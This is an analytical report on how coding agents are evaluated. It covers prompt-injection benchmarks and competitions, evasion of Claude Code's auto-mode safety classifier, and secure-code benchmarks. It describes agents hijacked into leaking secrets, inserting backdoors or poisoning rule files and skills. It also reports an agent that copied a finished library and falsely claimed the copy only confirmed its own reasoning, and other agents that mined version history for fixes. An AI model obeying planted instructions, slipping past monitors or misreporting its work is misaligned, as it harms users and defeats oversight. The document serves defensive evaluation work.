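UK AISI's *CodeIPI*, a small test for coding agents, follows this pattern. The agent works in an isolated container with Python, git and a testing tool, but no outside network connection. The container also holds canaries, which are fake secrets placed there to show whether the agent has touched them. The April 2026 version has 35 samples with a planted instruction and 10 without. The clean samples can catch agents that mistake an ordinary README for an attack. UK AISI also counts how often agents that resist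 a planted instruction point it out, which helps a developer more than resisting it silently.

A program can decide whether most attacks succeeded by checking the agent's tool calls or the files afterwards. Some goals need more judgement, and testers often use another language model to assess those. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of concealed injections, used both methods. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack. To count as a success, an attack usually had to pass the program's check and score above 7 on every criterion. The researchers took that threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data, so a slightly different threshold might have changed the results.

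Testers also need to run each attack several times. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again against the Claude and GPT models.

Finally, the tester has to measure the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes during the attacks, and a good report gives this figure next to the attack success rate. The attack success rate alone is not enough, because an agent that refuses every request would never be hijacked but would do no useful work.

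The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts, but testers have to decide what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, people made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. The paper reasonably divides by attempts, but a vendor comparing its own rate with the competition's would need to count the same way.

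The definition of success matters about as much. The official rate counts only attempts in which the agent took the harmful action and its final message hid the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid the attack in only about half of those, so its official rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's official rate was 0.5%, and the same arithmetic gives a harmful-action rate of roughly 2%. A company would probably want the higher figure, because a leaked key is a problem whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards.

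### Fixed sets, adaptive attacks and competitions

The cheapest way to test an agent is with a fixed set of attacks, which testers run unchanged against every product. AIShellJack, the set of rule-file attacks on Copilot and Cursor, is one example. A fixed set is good for comparing products, or versions of one product, because each faces the same attacks.

But fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly, because developers can train their models to resist published attacks and real attackers can try something else. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several sets. Attacks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn succeeded at most 1% of the time against either model. On DTap, a newer set, the rates were 40.0% for GPT-5.4 and 25.2% for Sonnet 4.5, and on one part of the paper's own benchmark they were 64.7% and 62.0%. A vendor that quoted only the AgentDojo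 results could have presented either model as almost immune. The tasks and harnesses also differed between sets, so newer attacks may not explain the whole gap.

Adaptive attacks, which the attacker tunes against a specific defence, are much closer to what a determined criminal would do. Dziemian and colleagues point out that they have beaten many defences that looked strong against fixed sets of attacks, including some with reported attack success rates of 0%. But the results depend on the attacker's skill and effort. If one team spends a month on Codex and another spends a day on Cursor, the two success rates are weak evidence of which product is safer. A report on an adaptive test therefore needs to state who the attackers were, how many attempts they had, and how much of the defence they could see.

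Open competitions offer prizes to anyone who can break the agents. They bring in a wider range of ideas than a single team is likely to have, and participants can adapt their attacks as they go. But the organisers can't control which targets people focus on, and a few skilled participants may produce a large share of the successes.

### What a competition found about coding

Gray Swan ran its competition over three weeks, with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They attacked 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding.

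The coding scenarios used copies of real open-source projects, GitHub-style reviews, and conversations taken from real coding tools. The attacker controlled one piece of text, such as a comment, a configuration file, or a pull request description. In some scenarios, the attacker tried to make the agent insert a backdoor while fixing a bug, so the competition covered some cases in which a hijacked agent writes insecure code.

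Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found that 2.51% of attempts to hijack coding agents succeeded. The rate was 3.13% for agents that operate a graphical interface and 4.82% for agents that use other tools. The researchers suggest that attacks on coding agents may have succeeded less often because the real conversations resembled the models' safety training. If so, attacks might succeed more often in less familiar kinds of projects.

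The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.41% to 2.62% for coding. The interval is narrow mainly because there were so many attempts, about 85,000 judging by its width. But these attempts were far from independent. In the competition as a whole, one participant produced a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. There were also only 15 coding scenarios, and with 15 different ones the rate could easily have fallen outside the interval.

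Averages also don't show how many scenarios an attacker can eventually break. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of any model, but at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. The 0.5% includes every failed experiment, whereas a real attacker could experiment in private on a copy of the agent and plant only the version that worked.

For this reason, I would be careful with the paper's description of its rates as an "upper bound" on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

 

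Participants saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, information real attackers usually wouldn't have. But participants had limited time, and the rates include their failed attempts.

Some attacks also worked on other models. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model can therefore get a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks collected from a weak one, even if other attacks work on it.

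The competition tested models rather than products. The organisers asked for vendors' extra filters to be off. Most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier. The 2.51% figure is therefore a useful warning about coding agents in general, but a buyer can't use it to choose between Claude Code and Codex.

### Codex and Claude Code on the same 30 cases

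Li and colleagues did test the two products, using their official default settings. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to write realistic tasks, attacks, files and web pages. They kept only the attacks that worked on a trial agent. Each successful attack cost less than $0.10, so testers can cheaply replace an outdated set of attacks.

The benchmark includes 30 standard cases, in which text in an email, file or web page is meant to hijack the agent within the same session. The attacks succeeded in seven cases (23.3%) against Codex with GPT-5.4 and in five (16.7%) against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

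A difference of two cases is too small to rank the products. With 30 cases, the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, standard for small samples) runs from about 12% to 41% for Codex and from 7% to 34% for Claude Code, so the two intervals mostly overlap. If both agents had a true rate of 20%, a gap of at least two cases would still appear more than half the time.

Codex also completed 70.0% of the legitimate tasks, while Claude Code completed only 36.7%. An agent that gives up early may never reach the step where it would have followed the planted instruction, so Claude Code's lower hijacking rate could come partly from doing less work. The agents also used different models, so nobody can tell from these results whether the harness or the model caused the difference.

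The larger difference was in attacks that persist between sessions. In 60 cases, the attacker tried to get the agent to save a malicious instruction in its rule file or install a malicious skill, which is a reusable package of instructions. Codex did so in 65.0% of cases and Claude Code in 26.7%. The intervals are about 52% to 76% and 17% to 39%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The two agents completed similar shares of the legitimate tasks, 61.7% and 56.7%. In another 60 cases, the malicious instruction was already in place, and the rates were 65.0% and 21.7%.

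These rates are useful for comparing agents on the same cases, as long as the comparison names the model each agent used. None of them predicts how often a customer's agent will be hijacked. Li and colleagues discarded attacks that failed on the trial agent, which raises the rates, and did not tune the remaining attacks against Codex or Claude Code, which lowers them.

### No successes in 720 attempts

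In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default on most plans. In this mode, a second model (the classifier) replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes results from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a startup that says in a job advert (*AI Red Teamer*) that it works with leading AI companies.

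Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, for example by leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. The testers used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on July 17. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Some attacks succeeded against Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, both in Auto-review, which is comparable to auto mode, and in Full Access, which has fewer safeguards.

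A test with zero successes gives a buyer an upper limit on the true success rate. If that rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For 720 attempts, the limit is about 0.4%.

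But if a model almost always reacts to the same text in the same way, running each scenario ten times adds very little, and the test has only 72 independent results. The limit is then about 4%. The true limit is probably between the two, and the scores for each scenario would show roughly where. The table applies both assumptions to all the results.

| Agent, model and mode | Successes in 720 attempts | 95% range if all runs are independent | 95% range if only the scenarios are |
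|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 for each model | Below 0.4% | Below 4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 42 (5.83%) | 4% to 8% | 2% to 14% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 137 (19.03%) | 16% to 22% | 12% to 30% |

Neither range covers kinds of attack that Trajectory Labs didn't include. Statistics can show how well the 72 scenarios represent similar ones, but not whether those scenarios resemble future attacks.

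Claude Code clearly did better than Codex on these scenarios, but it is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary coding. Anthropic says that both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in the vendors' own browser extensions, and that the results should be read as measuring the underlying model. The OpenAI model did worse on tasks that involved a browser, so the text-only results are more relevant to a developer whose agent only reads code and runs commands. By the time Anthropic published, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the comparison.

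The zero is weak evidence for auto mode because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. According to the announcement, Trajectory Labs also ran them in a mode that skips permission checks, and on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode could improve the result by only about two attacks. The test is good evidence about the Claude models, but it can hardly show whether the classifier works. It is more informative about OpenAI's Auto-review, which came with a drop of more than two thirds in successful attacks on Codex.

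The attacks were not adaptive either. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. This was fair to both vendors, and keeping the scenarios from Anthropic prevented it from training on them. But nobody in this test spent weeks looking for weaknesses in Opus 5 with auto mode on, as a determined attacker would.

Anthropic calls the evaluation "independent" and also says that it commissioned the work. The announcement gives the product versions and the number of scenarios and runs, which is more than most vendors disclose. It does not include the scenarios or the share of legitimate tasks that each agent completed. Without that share, a reader can't rule out that one agent was safer partly because it did less, as may have happened with Claude Code in the test by Li and colleagues.

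In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) finds it easy to believe that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve every action. He is less convinced that Anthropic has solved prompt injection, and wants more independent confirmation.

### An attack outside the set

According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported on August 26, less than three weeks after the announcement, that an attack from outside the set worked against Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. It succeeded in three or four of five runs per configuration.

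This is consistent with the success rate of zero, because Trajectory Labs estimated how often a certain collection of attacks works on average, while Rehberger looked for one attack that works and was free to discard everything that didn't. Suppose there are 10,000 possible attacks and 20 of them work reliably. A tester who picks 72 at random will miss all 20 about 87% of the time and report a success rate of zero. An attacker who finds one of the 20 can use it over and over.

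Rehberger warned that his samples were small and did not present them as a general success rate. His three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate between about 23% and 88%. Even an exact rate would apply only to his attack, so a buyer can't get a better estimate by combining it with the results of the 720 attempts.

Anthropic did not treat the report as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, Anthropic says auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and customers should rely on operating-system isolation and limits on network access for security. Crosley considers this an honest answer but thinks Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. He has a point, because a developer who saw only the August announcement could easily have thought the classifier protected them more than Anthropic believes it does.

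The test also covered a version that customers soon stopped using. By September 1, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.257, which narrowed what auto mode approves without asking. The change may well have made the product safer, but the July result doesn't cover the newer version.

### How often the classifier misses

Testers can also examine the classifier separately by giving it dangerous actions and measuring the share it lets through, which is its miss rate. The miss rate differs from an attack success rate because an attacker first has to get the model to attempt the action.

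Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

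The comparison probably exaggerates how careless developers are. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or passwords at risk. Somebody protecting a production database might read the prompts more carefully. Still, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, and the gap in the study is so large that auto mode would probably still do better than a typical user. The study doesn't give a false alarm rate alongside the 89%, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%.

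Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. A model also graded the harm, and its mistakes might differ between the groups.

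A pilot with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, was better designed for checking whether a fix worked. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that got past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

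*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, found a miss rate of 81.0%, compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported. The two rates are not directly comparable because the study used tasks that were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised, while Anthropic's figure came from ordinary production traffic.

Multiplying the model's failure rate by the classifier's gives the rate of successful attacks only if the two failures are unrelated. In that case, if a model attempts a harmful action in 0.09% of attacks and the classifier misses 11% of harmful actions, about 0.01% of attacks should succeed. But an attacker who can experiment will look for harmful actions that the model treats as helpful and the classifier labels harmless, and those may well be the same actions. The combined rate then depends on how much the two systems'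 failures overlap, which testers can measure only by attacking the whole product.

### Small rates over many attempts

Even if each attempt has a low success rate, an attacker who can try many times can be likely to succeed. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. At 0.4% per attempt, an attacker has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. At the competition's 2.51% rate for coding, the chance is about 92% in 100 attempts.

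The 0.4% is the highest attack success rate against Claude Code that remains plausible after 720 failures, on the more generous assumption about independence. The true rate could be much lower. If it were 0.04%, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once, and if no attack of this kind worked, the chance would be zero. The test by Trajectory Labs can't distinguish between these cases. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, testers would need nearly 60,000 independent attempts without a success. They are unlikely to write that many different scenarios by hand, though automated methods like AutoRedClaw might make such a test feasible.

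Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. It greatly overstates the danger if a thousand copies of the same text all fail for the same reason, as they may. But an attacker who sees how the agent responds can improve the text each time, which gives later attempts a better chance than the first.

The number of hijacking attempts an agent faces depends on where it works. An agent that sorts public issues for a popular project could receive 1,000 hostile messages in a year, while one that works only on a company's private code may receive very few, although the packages and web pages it reads still come from strangers. Customers in these two situations could reasonably make different decisions about which credentials to give the agent, even if they saw the same test result.

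## Benchmarks of the security of the code agents write

A coding agent that resists every hijacking attempt can still write insecure code for an honest user. Researchers measure the security of agents' code in two main ways. In a task benchmark, the agent makes one change to an existing project, and separate sets of tests check whether the change works and whether it is secure. In a build study, agents write whole applications, which the researchers then scan or attack.

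### Rebuilding features that people once got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark whose tasks come from security flaws that developers have already fixed in open-source Python projects. Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and accepting the resulting code with little review.

To make a task, the researchers find a change that fixed a security flaw and go back to the version just before it. One agent deletes the feature that contained the flaw, and another writes a request for the missing feature without mentioning security. The agent under test then writes the feature. The project's older tests check whether the new code works, and the tests added with the fix check whether it contains the same flaw.

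One task concerns a library that keeps a website's users logged in. The agent's code recorded when each session began and how long it should last, but never checked whether that time had passed. A stolen login cookie would therefore keep working long after it should have expired. An honest user would notice nothing wrong, and the code passed the functional tests.

Zhao and colleagues checked each task by running its tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail, the original insecure version had to pass only the functional tests, and the fixed version had to pass everything. This shows that the tests can tell these versions apart, but not that they accept every secure solution. Five software engineers reviewed the security tests for 200 tasks and judged that 49.5% would accept any secure alternative, 44% might reject an unusual one, and 6.5% were tied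 to the original developer's fix. After rewriting tests and dropping some tasks, the researchers kept 186. Agents' scores on the older set of 200 may therefore be slightly too low.

SWE-agent, an open-source harness, wrote working code more often than any other agent tested when it ran Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. Its code worked in 57.0% of tasks and both worked and was secure in 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions still had the flaw. Its prompt already included a reminder to follow good security practice. Naming the type of weakness to avoid raised the share of tasks with working and secure code only to 15.1%. When the agent instead had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list, that share was 14.5%, but the share with working code fell to 50.0%.

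A solution that doesn't work counts as a failure on security too, so the 11.8% figure doesn't mean that the other 88.2% of solutions were vulnerable. A pass also doesn't mean that the code is secure in general. Each task's security tests, 3.5 on average, target one historical flaw, and an agent could avoid that flaw while introducing another. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that tests are only a proxy for security and that the benchmark covers mainly Python.

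### The Agent Security League

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, runs commercial coding agents on SusVibes and publishes the scores as the Agent Security League. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) explains that each pairing of a harness and a model gets one attempt per task. The agent can run the functional tests while it works but never sees the security tests.

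In a June 2026 copy of Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the best functional score was 84.9% and the best security score was 24.0%. Both records had fallen by September 8, when Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, gave these results:

| Model and harness | Works and is secure | Works | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
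| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 37.4% | 87.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 34.1% | 82.1% | 41.5% |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 32.4% | 73.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 20.1% | 67.6% | 29.7% |
| Fable 5.0 in Claude Code | 19.6% | 60.3% | 32.4% |

These are large improvements in a few months, so claims that agents' security scores have stalled are out of date. But the leading agent still left the flaw in 89 of its 156 working solutions, and a developer who merges whatever passes the project's tests would have accepted all 89.

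Haynes credits the two newest models with raising the last column from roughly 30% to 42%, but Opus 5 had already reached 43.9%. Fable 5.1's working code is no more likely to be secure than Opus 5's, but its security score is higher because more of its code works.

The harness also affects how secure the code is. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, June 2026) reported security scores of 29% for Fable 5 in Cursor and 19% for the same model in Claude Code. On 25 tasks, the model produced a secure solution only in Cursor, and on 13 of those, its code from Claude Code worked but still had the flaw. In one case, the model's first draft in Claude Code checked every file path it received. Claude Code rejected the edit because the model had not yet read the file, and the model left out one of the checks when it rewrote the code.

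During the run, Cursor served a mix of two Fable 5 variants, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Some of the ten-point gap could therefore come from this mix rather than from the harness.

### How wrong answers got into the scores

Endor Labs has published an unusually detailed account of its own benchmark's failures. The first problem was that each project came with its full version history, which contained the original fix. Agents were told not to look there, but SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 163 of 200 tasks, so its raw score mostly measured its ability to find the existing fix. Endor Labs tightened the instructions, began checking the agents' actions, and stopped giving credit for copied fixes. Zhao and colleagues now remove the version history.

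*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes three more problems, which emerged in June when Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to have set a new record.

**The grader counted failures without checking which tests had failed.** Some projects have a few tests that fail for unrelated reasons, so the grader tolerated a set number of failures. In one task it allowed three. The agent's code failed two tests, including the only security test, but the grader still marked the code as secure. In other tasks it wrongly failed code that had passed the security tests.

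In a task based on the Mako library, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found a finished copy of the library among the installed packages. It read the missing function there, wrote that the copy merely confirmed its own reasoning, and then reproduced the function character for character. Compagna found no such reasoning earlier in the log. Endor Labs confirmed six cases of this kind.

SusVibes uses public code, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. Some agents reproduced long comments from the original fix word for word, or named the CVE even though the task didn't mention it. Memorised fixes made up 137 of the 182 cases of cheating that Endor Labs confirmed. "Cheating" is perhaps a harsh word, since a model may not be able to distinguish a fix it memorised from one it worked out, but a score that includes memorised fixes is weak evidence of how the model would handle a company's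 private code.

The June corrections lowered the security score of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 from 23.5% to 14.5%. Cursor with the same model fell from 24.7% to 20.7% and lost its apparent lead. In April, *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) had reported the first security score above 20%, but the best score for that model after the corrections was 18.4%. Some scores rose, including that of Codex with GPT-5.4, which gained 4.5 points.

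The treatment of memorised fixes can still decide which agent ranks first. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) reports that Opus 5 scores 46.4% if memorised fixes count as successes and 32.4% if they count as failures, while Fable 5.1 scores 41.3% and 37.4%. Endor Labs ranks agents by the lower figure, which puts Fable 5.1 ahead. But a model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out, so counting it as a failure may be too strict. Opus 5's true ability on these tasks could lie anywhere between its two scores, a range that contains all of Fable 5.1's. The League therefore can't show which of the two models writes more secure code for projects it has never seen.

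Both ranges also assume that Endor Labs catches every memorised fix. Its software flags suspicious solutions, and a language model judges each one. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that this process flagged 16 of Astra's solutions and confirmed none. This is good evidence that Astra did not copy long passages, but weaker evidence that it remembered nothing, because a model that recalls the idea behind a fix and implements it differently leaves much less to detect. In 12 of the 17 cases confirmed against Fable 5.1, the model had remembered the structure of a fix but written different code.

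In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found similar flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of whether agents can fix bugs. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

Replacing a benchmark can change the apparent ranking of models as much as correcting it can. VentureBeat reports that the leading models scored within a narrow band on a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. On DeepSWE, a new set of 113 tasks from the startup Datacurve, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model. Neither benchmark measures security, but the choice of model would seem to matter much more to a buyer who saw only the DeepSWE results than to one who saw only those from SWE-Bench Pro.

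### What another team would need to repeat a result

To repeat a benchmark result, another team first needs the exact model and harness. Endor Labs ran Fable 5.1 on version 2.1.258 of Claude Code, but Opus 5 and Fable 5.0 on version 2.1.156. It discloses this, so readers can see that comparing Fable 5.1 with the other two changes both the model and the harness. An outsider may be unable to recreate the mix of Fable 5 variants in Cursor, because the vendor controlled which one answered.

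An evaluation should report its time limit along with the version numbers. Astra reached the League's one-hour cap on 29 tasks. Endor Labs graded the code Astra had written by then, and 12 of the 29 solutions passed the security tests. Fable 5.1 never reached the cap, but a longer limit might have raised Astra's score.

The tests also need to run in the same environment each time. SusVibes and the League use containers, which package a project with fixed versions of the software it needs. But a container also reproduces any mistake in the setup, such as the copy of Mako that was among the packages installed in the workspace. Evaluators should therefore search the environment for the finished code before a run.

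Published prompts and logs let outsiders look for mistakes that the evaluators missed. Zhao and colleagues publish their code, tasks and prompts. In the Mako task, the log exposed the copying because it showed what the agent had opened just before it wrote the function. A final score would not have exposed it, since the code passed for a reason that looked legitimate.

The three-version check in SusVibes is a good start at testing the grader, but evaluators should also write several secure solutions that differ from the original fix, along with some insecure ones that look secure, and report how often the grader misjudges them. Endor Labs could test its detector of memorised fixes in a similar way, by deliberately showing a model some fixes, mixing the resulting solutions with others for tasks based on fixes published after the model was trained, and counting the detector's mistakes.

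Even with identical versions and a perfect grader, scores depend a lot on chance when each task is run only once. Before launching the League, Endor Labs repeated some of the SusVibes experiments. Zhao and colleagues had reported that 61.0% of SWE-agent's solutions with Claude Sonnet 4 worked and 10.5% were secure, while Endor Labs got 55.0% and 7.5%. It considered this within the normal variation for such tests, which is plausible. The difference in the security score is six of the 200 tasks. Fable 5.1's lead over Astra in September was also six tasks, 67 against 61, so a second run could well put Astra first.

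Published scores can also change without a new run. *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) reported a security score of 23.5% for that agent in July, but Endor Labs reported 20.1% in September. The scores differ by about six tasks, and the one case of cheating confirmed by September can explain at most one of those. Two September posts also give Fable 5.1 scores that differ by half a point, or one task. Small corrections are normal in a live benchmark, but a dated list of them would let buyers work out which score a vendor is quoting.

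Scores attributed to SusVibes can also cover different sets of tasks. For the League, Endor Labs leaves out tasks whose security tests it considers too strict, and 67 successes at 37.4% implies that about 179 of the original 200 tasks count. The current version of SusVibes has 186 tasks, some with rewritten tests.

**Private tasks** would do the most to prevent memorisation, but outsiders can't check them and are less likely to spot a bad grader. One compromise is to keep new tasks private for a year and then publish them with all the logs. Another is to keep making tasks from newly fixed flaws, which the SusVibes method allows. Endor Labs and the SusVibes researchers are also considering changing the names and structure of existing projects so that models no longer recognise them.

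### Studies of whole applications

Task benchmarks leave out many of the decisions an agent makes when it builds something from scratch, such as how users log in or which data each of them can see. Three security companies have published build studies, which include these decisions. DryRun found at least one flaw in 26 of 30 pull requests. Tenzai found 69 flaws in 15 applications. Theori confirmed 434 of 8,827 raw detections across 28 applications.

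Theori's initial count was 315 problems per application, but only 15.5 were confirmed as separate flaws, a drop of about 95%. A build study that counts scanner alerts is therefore not comparable with one that counts confirmed flaws, even if both call them vulnerabilities.

The choice of scanner also makes a large difference. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes an experiment by Echo, a software security firm, in which three AI models searched the same three open-source libraries for flaws. Only one of the 121 possible flaws appeared in all three models' results, and 100 appeared in just one model's. The results even differed on whether one behaviour was a critical flaw or a documented feature.

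Echo then tried to confirm the more serious findings by having software exploit them, and 42 of the 55 it tested were confirmed this way. It did not test findings rated medium or low, and it warned that the 42 might include duplicates. Each model also ran only once. If Echo had used only one of the three models, it would have published a different number of flaws for the same code. The libraries were existing projects, not agents' work, but the same difficulty applies to any study that counts flaws with a scanner.

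Hidden tests avoid this problem because the evaluators know in advance which flaw to look for, and anyone with the tests can check whether that old flaw has returned. However, SusVibes misses every other flaw. A scan can find many kinds of flaws but also raises false alarms. A careful build study would therefore scan widely, confirm the findings by attacking the application, and publish the counts at each stage.

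In a simpler design, the scanner company Veracode (2026) tested 18 models on code that could contain one of four types of weakness. The average security pass rate was 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the best at 73%. These are far higher than the League's scores, but Veracode tested models on narrow problems, not agents working in large projects. Pass rates were 87% for cryptography and 84% for SQL injection, but only 18% for cross-site scripting and 13% for log injection, so an evaluator could move the average up or down by 20 points by changing the mix of weaknesses.

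| Study | What the figure measures | Result | What could change it without any change in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security League | Share of tasks where the code works and avoids one known flaw | 37.4% for the leader | Testing for other flaws too |
| Veracode | Share of tests without the weakness in question | 62% on average | A different mix of weaknesses |
| DryRun | Share of pull requests with at least one flaw | 26 of 30 (87%) | Dividing the code into smaller pull requests |
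| Tenzai | Flaws per application | 69 in 15 (4.6) | Counting a repeated mistake once, or every time it appears |
| Theori | Confirmed flaws per application | 434 in 28 (15.5) | A stricter or looser rule for confirming a flaw |

These results cannot be ranked together. DryRun's 87% is not necessarily worse than the League's figures, because it depends heavily on the size of a pull request. If each of the 26 flawed pull requests had exactly one flaw and the developers had split each of the 30 pull requests into ten, the same code would have flaws in 26 of 300, or about 9%. Tenzai's and Theori's averages use the same unit, but a large application offers more opportunities for mistakes than a small one. Even if the applications were of similar size, a higher count could mean worse code or a more thorough search.

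Build studies are better for finding out what kinds of mistakes agents make. For example, if several agents fail to check whether a user is allowed to see a record, a buyer's reviewers should look for that mistake first, whatever the overall rate of mistakes was.

### Who sells the scanners

Security companies produced or funded much of this evidence, and they benefit if customers believe that agents write insecure code and that someone needs to check it. Endor Labs, Veracode and DryRun sell tools that check code, and Tenzai and Theori sell security testing. Checkmarx, another scanner company, funded a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov.

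This interest shows most clearly in how the companies describe their results. In its press release for the League's launch, Endor Labs (2026) wrote that the best security score, 17.3%, left "over 80% of outputs vulnerable". But only 62.6% of that agent's solutions worked, so the 80% includes about 37% that didn't work as well as about 45% that worked but failed the security tests. A month earlier, announcing its product AURI, Endor Labs (2026) wrote that only 10% of code is both functionally correct and secure. That figure matches the early SusVibes result for one agent on tasks chosen because they had once gone wrong, but it has very little support as a claim about code in general.

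Veracode's release likewise recommends combining a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner. The release's pass rates can't show whether this is good advice, because they measure the models without a scanner.

Endor Labs also has reasons to favour two companies whose agents it ranks, Cursor and OpenAI. Endor Labs (2026) quotes a Cursor executive who mentions a partnership with Endor Labs, which also integrates its tools with an OpenAI security programme. There is no sign that these ties have affected a score. The June corrections lowered the scores of several Cursor pairings. They also raised Codex's, which counts against the idea that Endor Labs wants every agent to look bad.

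A scanner vendor can offset its conflict of interest most convincingly by letting others check its results without relying on its judgement. If it published the applications and a way to reproduce each flaw, anyone could confirm the count, as with a code-audit report. SusVibes partly makes this possible for the League because academics created the tasks and the tests are public. Endor Labs would still need to publish the agents' solutions and logs, because its decisions about cheating now change some scores by more than ten points.

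If a study relies on a scanner, the evaluators could also run a competitor's scanner on the same code and publish both results. They could define what counts as a flaw before looking at the results, and have outsiders who don't know which agent wrote the code check a random sample of the findings. A funder can help by giving up any right to delay or edit the report. These measures would not be especially expensive, and a company that believes its own figures has little to lose by accepting them.

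### Would people do better?

None of these figures shows whether agents write less secure code than people do. Every task in SusVibes exists because a human developer wrote the feature insecurely, so the original developers would score zero on security. In the League's launch release, however, Compagna suggests that human developers have the contextual awareness and good practice that agents lack.

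That zero is not a fair human baseline, because Zhao and colleagues selected the cases where people had failed. Another developer given the same request might well have avoided the flaw. The selection also makes the agents look worse than they would on ordinary work, since mistakes are easy to make on these tasks and reviewers missed them at least once. A 57% failure rate among Fable 5.1's working solutions therefore doesn't mean that 57% of the code it writes for a customer will be vulnerable.

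For a company deciding whether to let agents write code, the comparison with people matters more than the absolute rate. If its developers would leave the flaw in 60% of their working solutions, using Fable 5.1 would not make those features less secure. If they would leave it in 20%, the agent would nearly triple the number of flaws. An agent with the same flaw rate as a person but three times the output would also produce three times as many flaws, and the company's reviewers might not be able to keep up.

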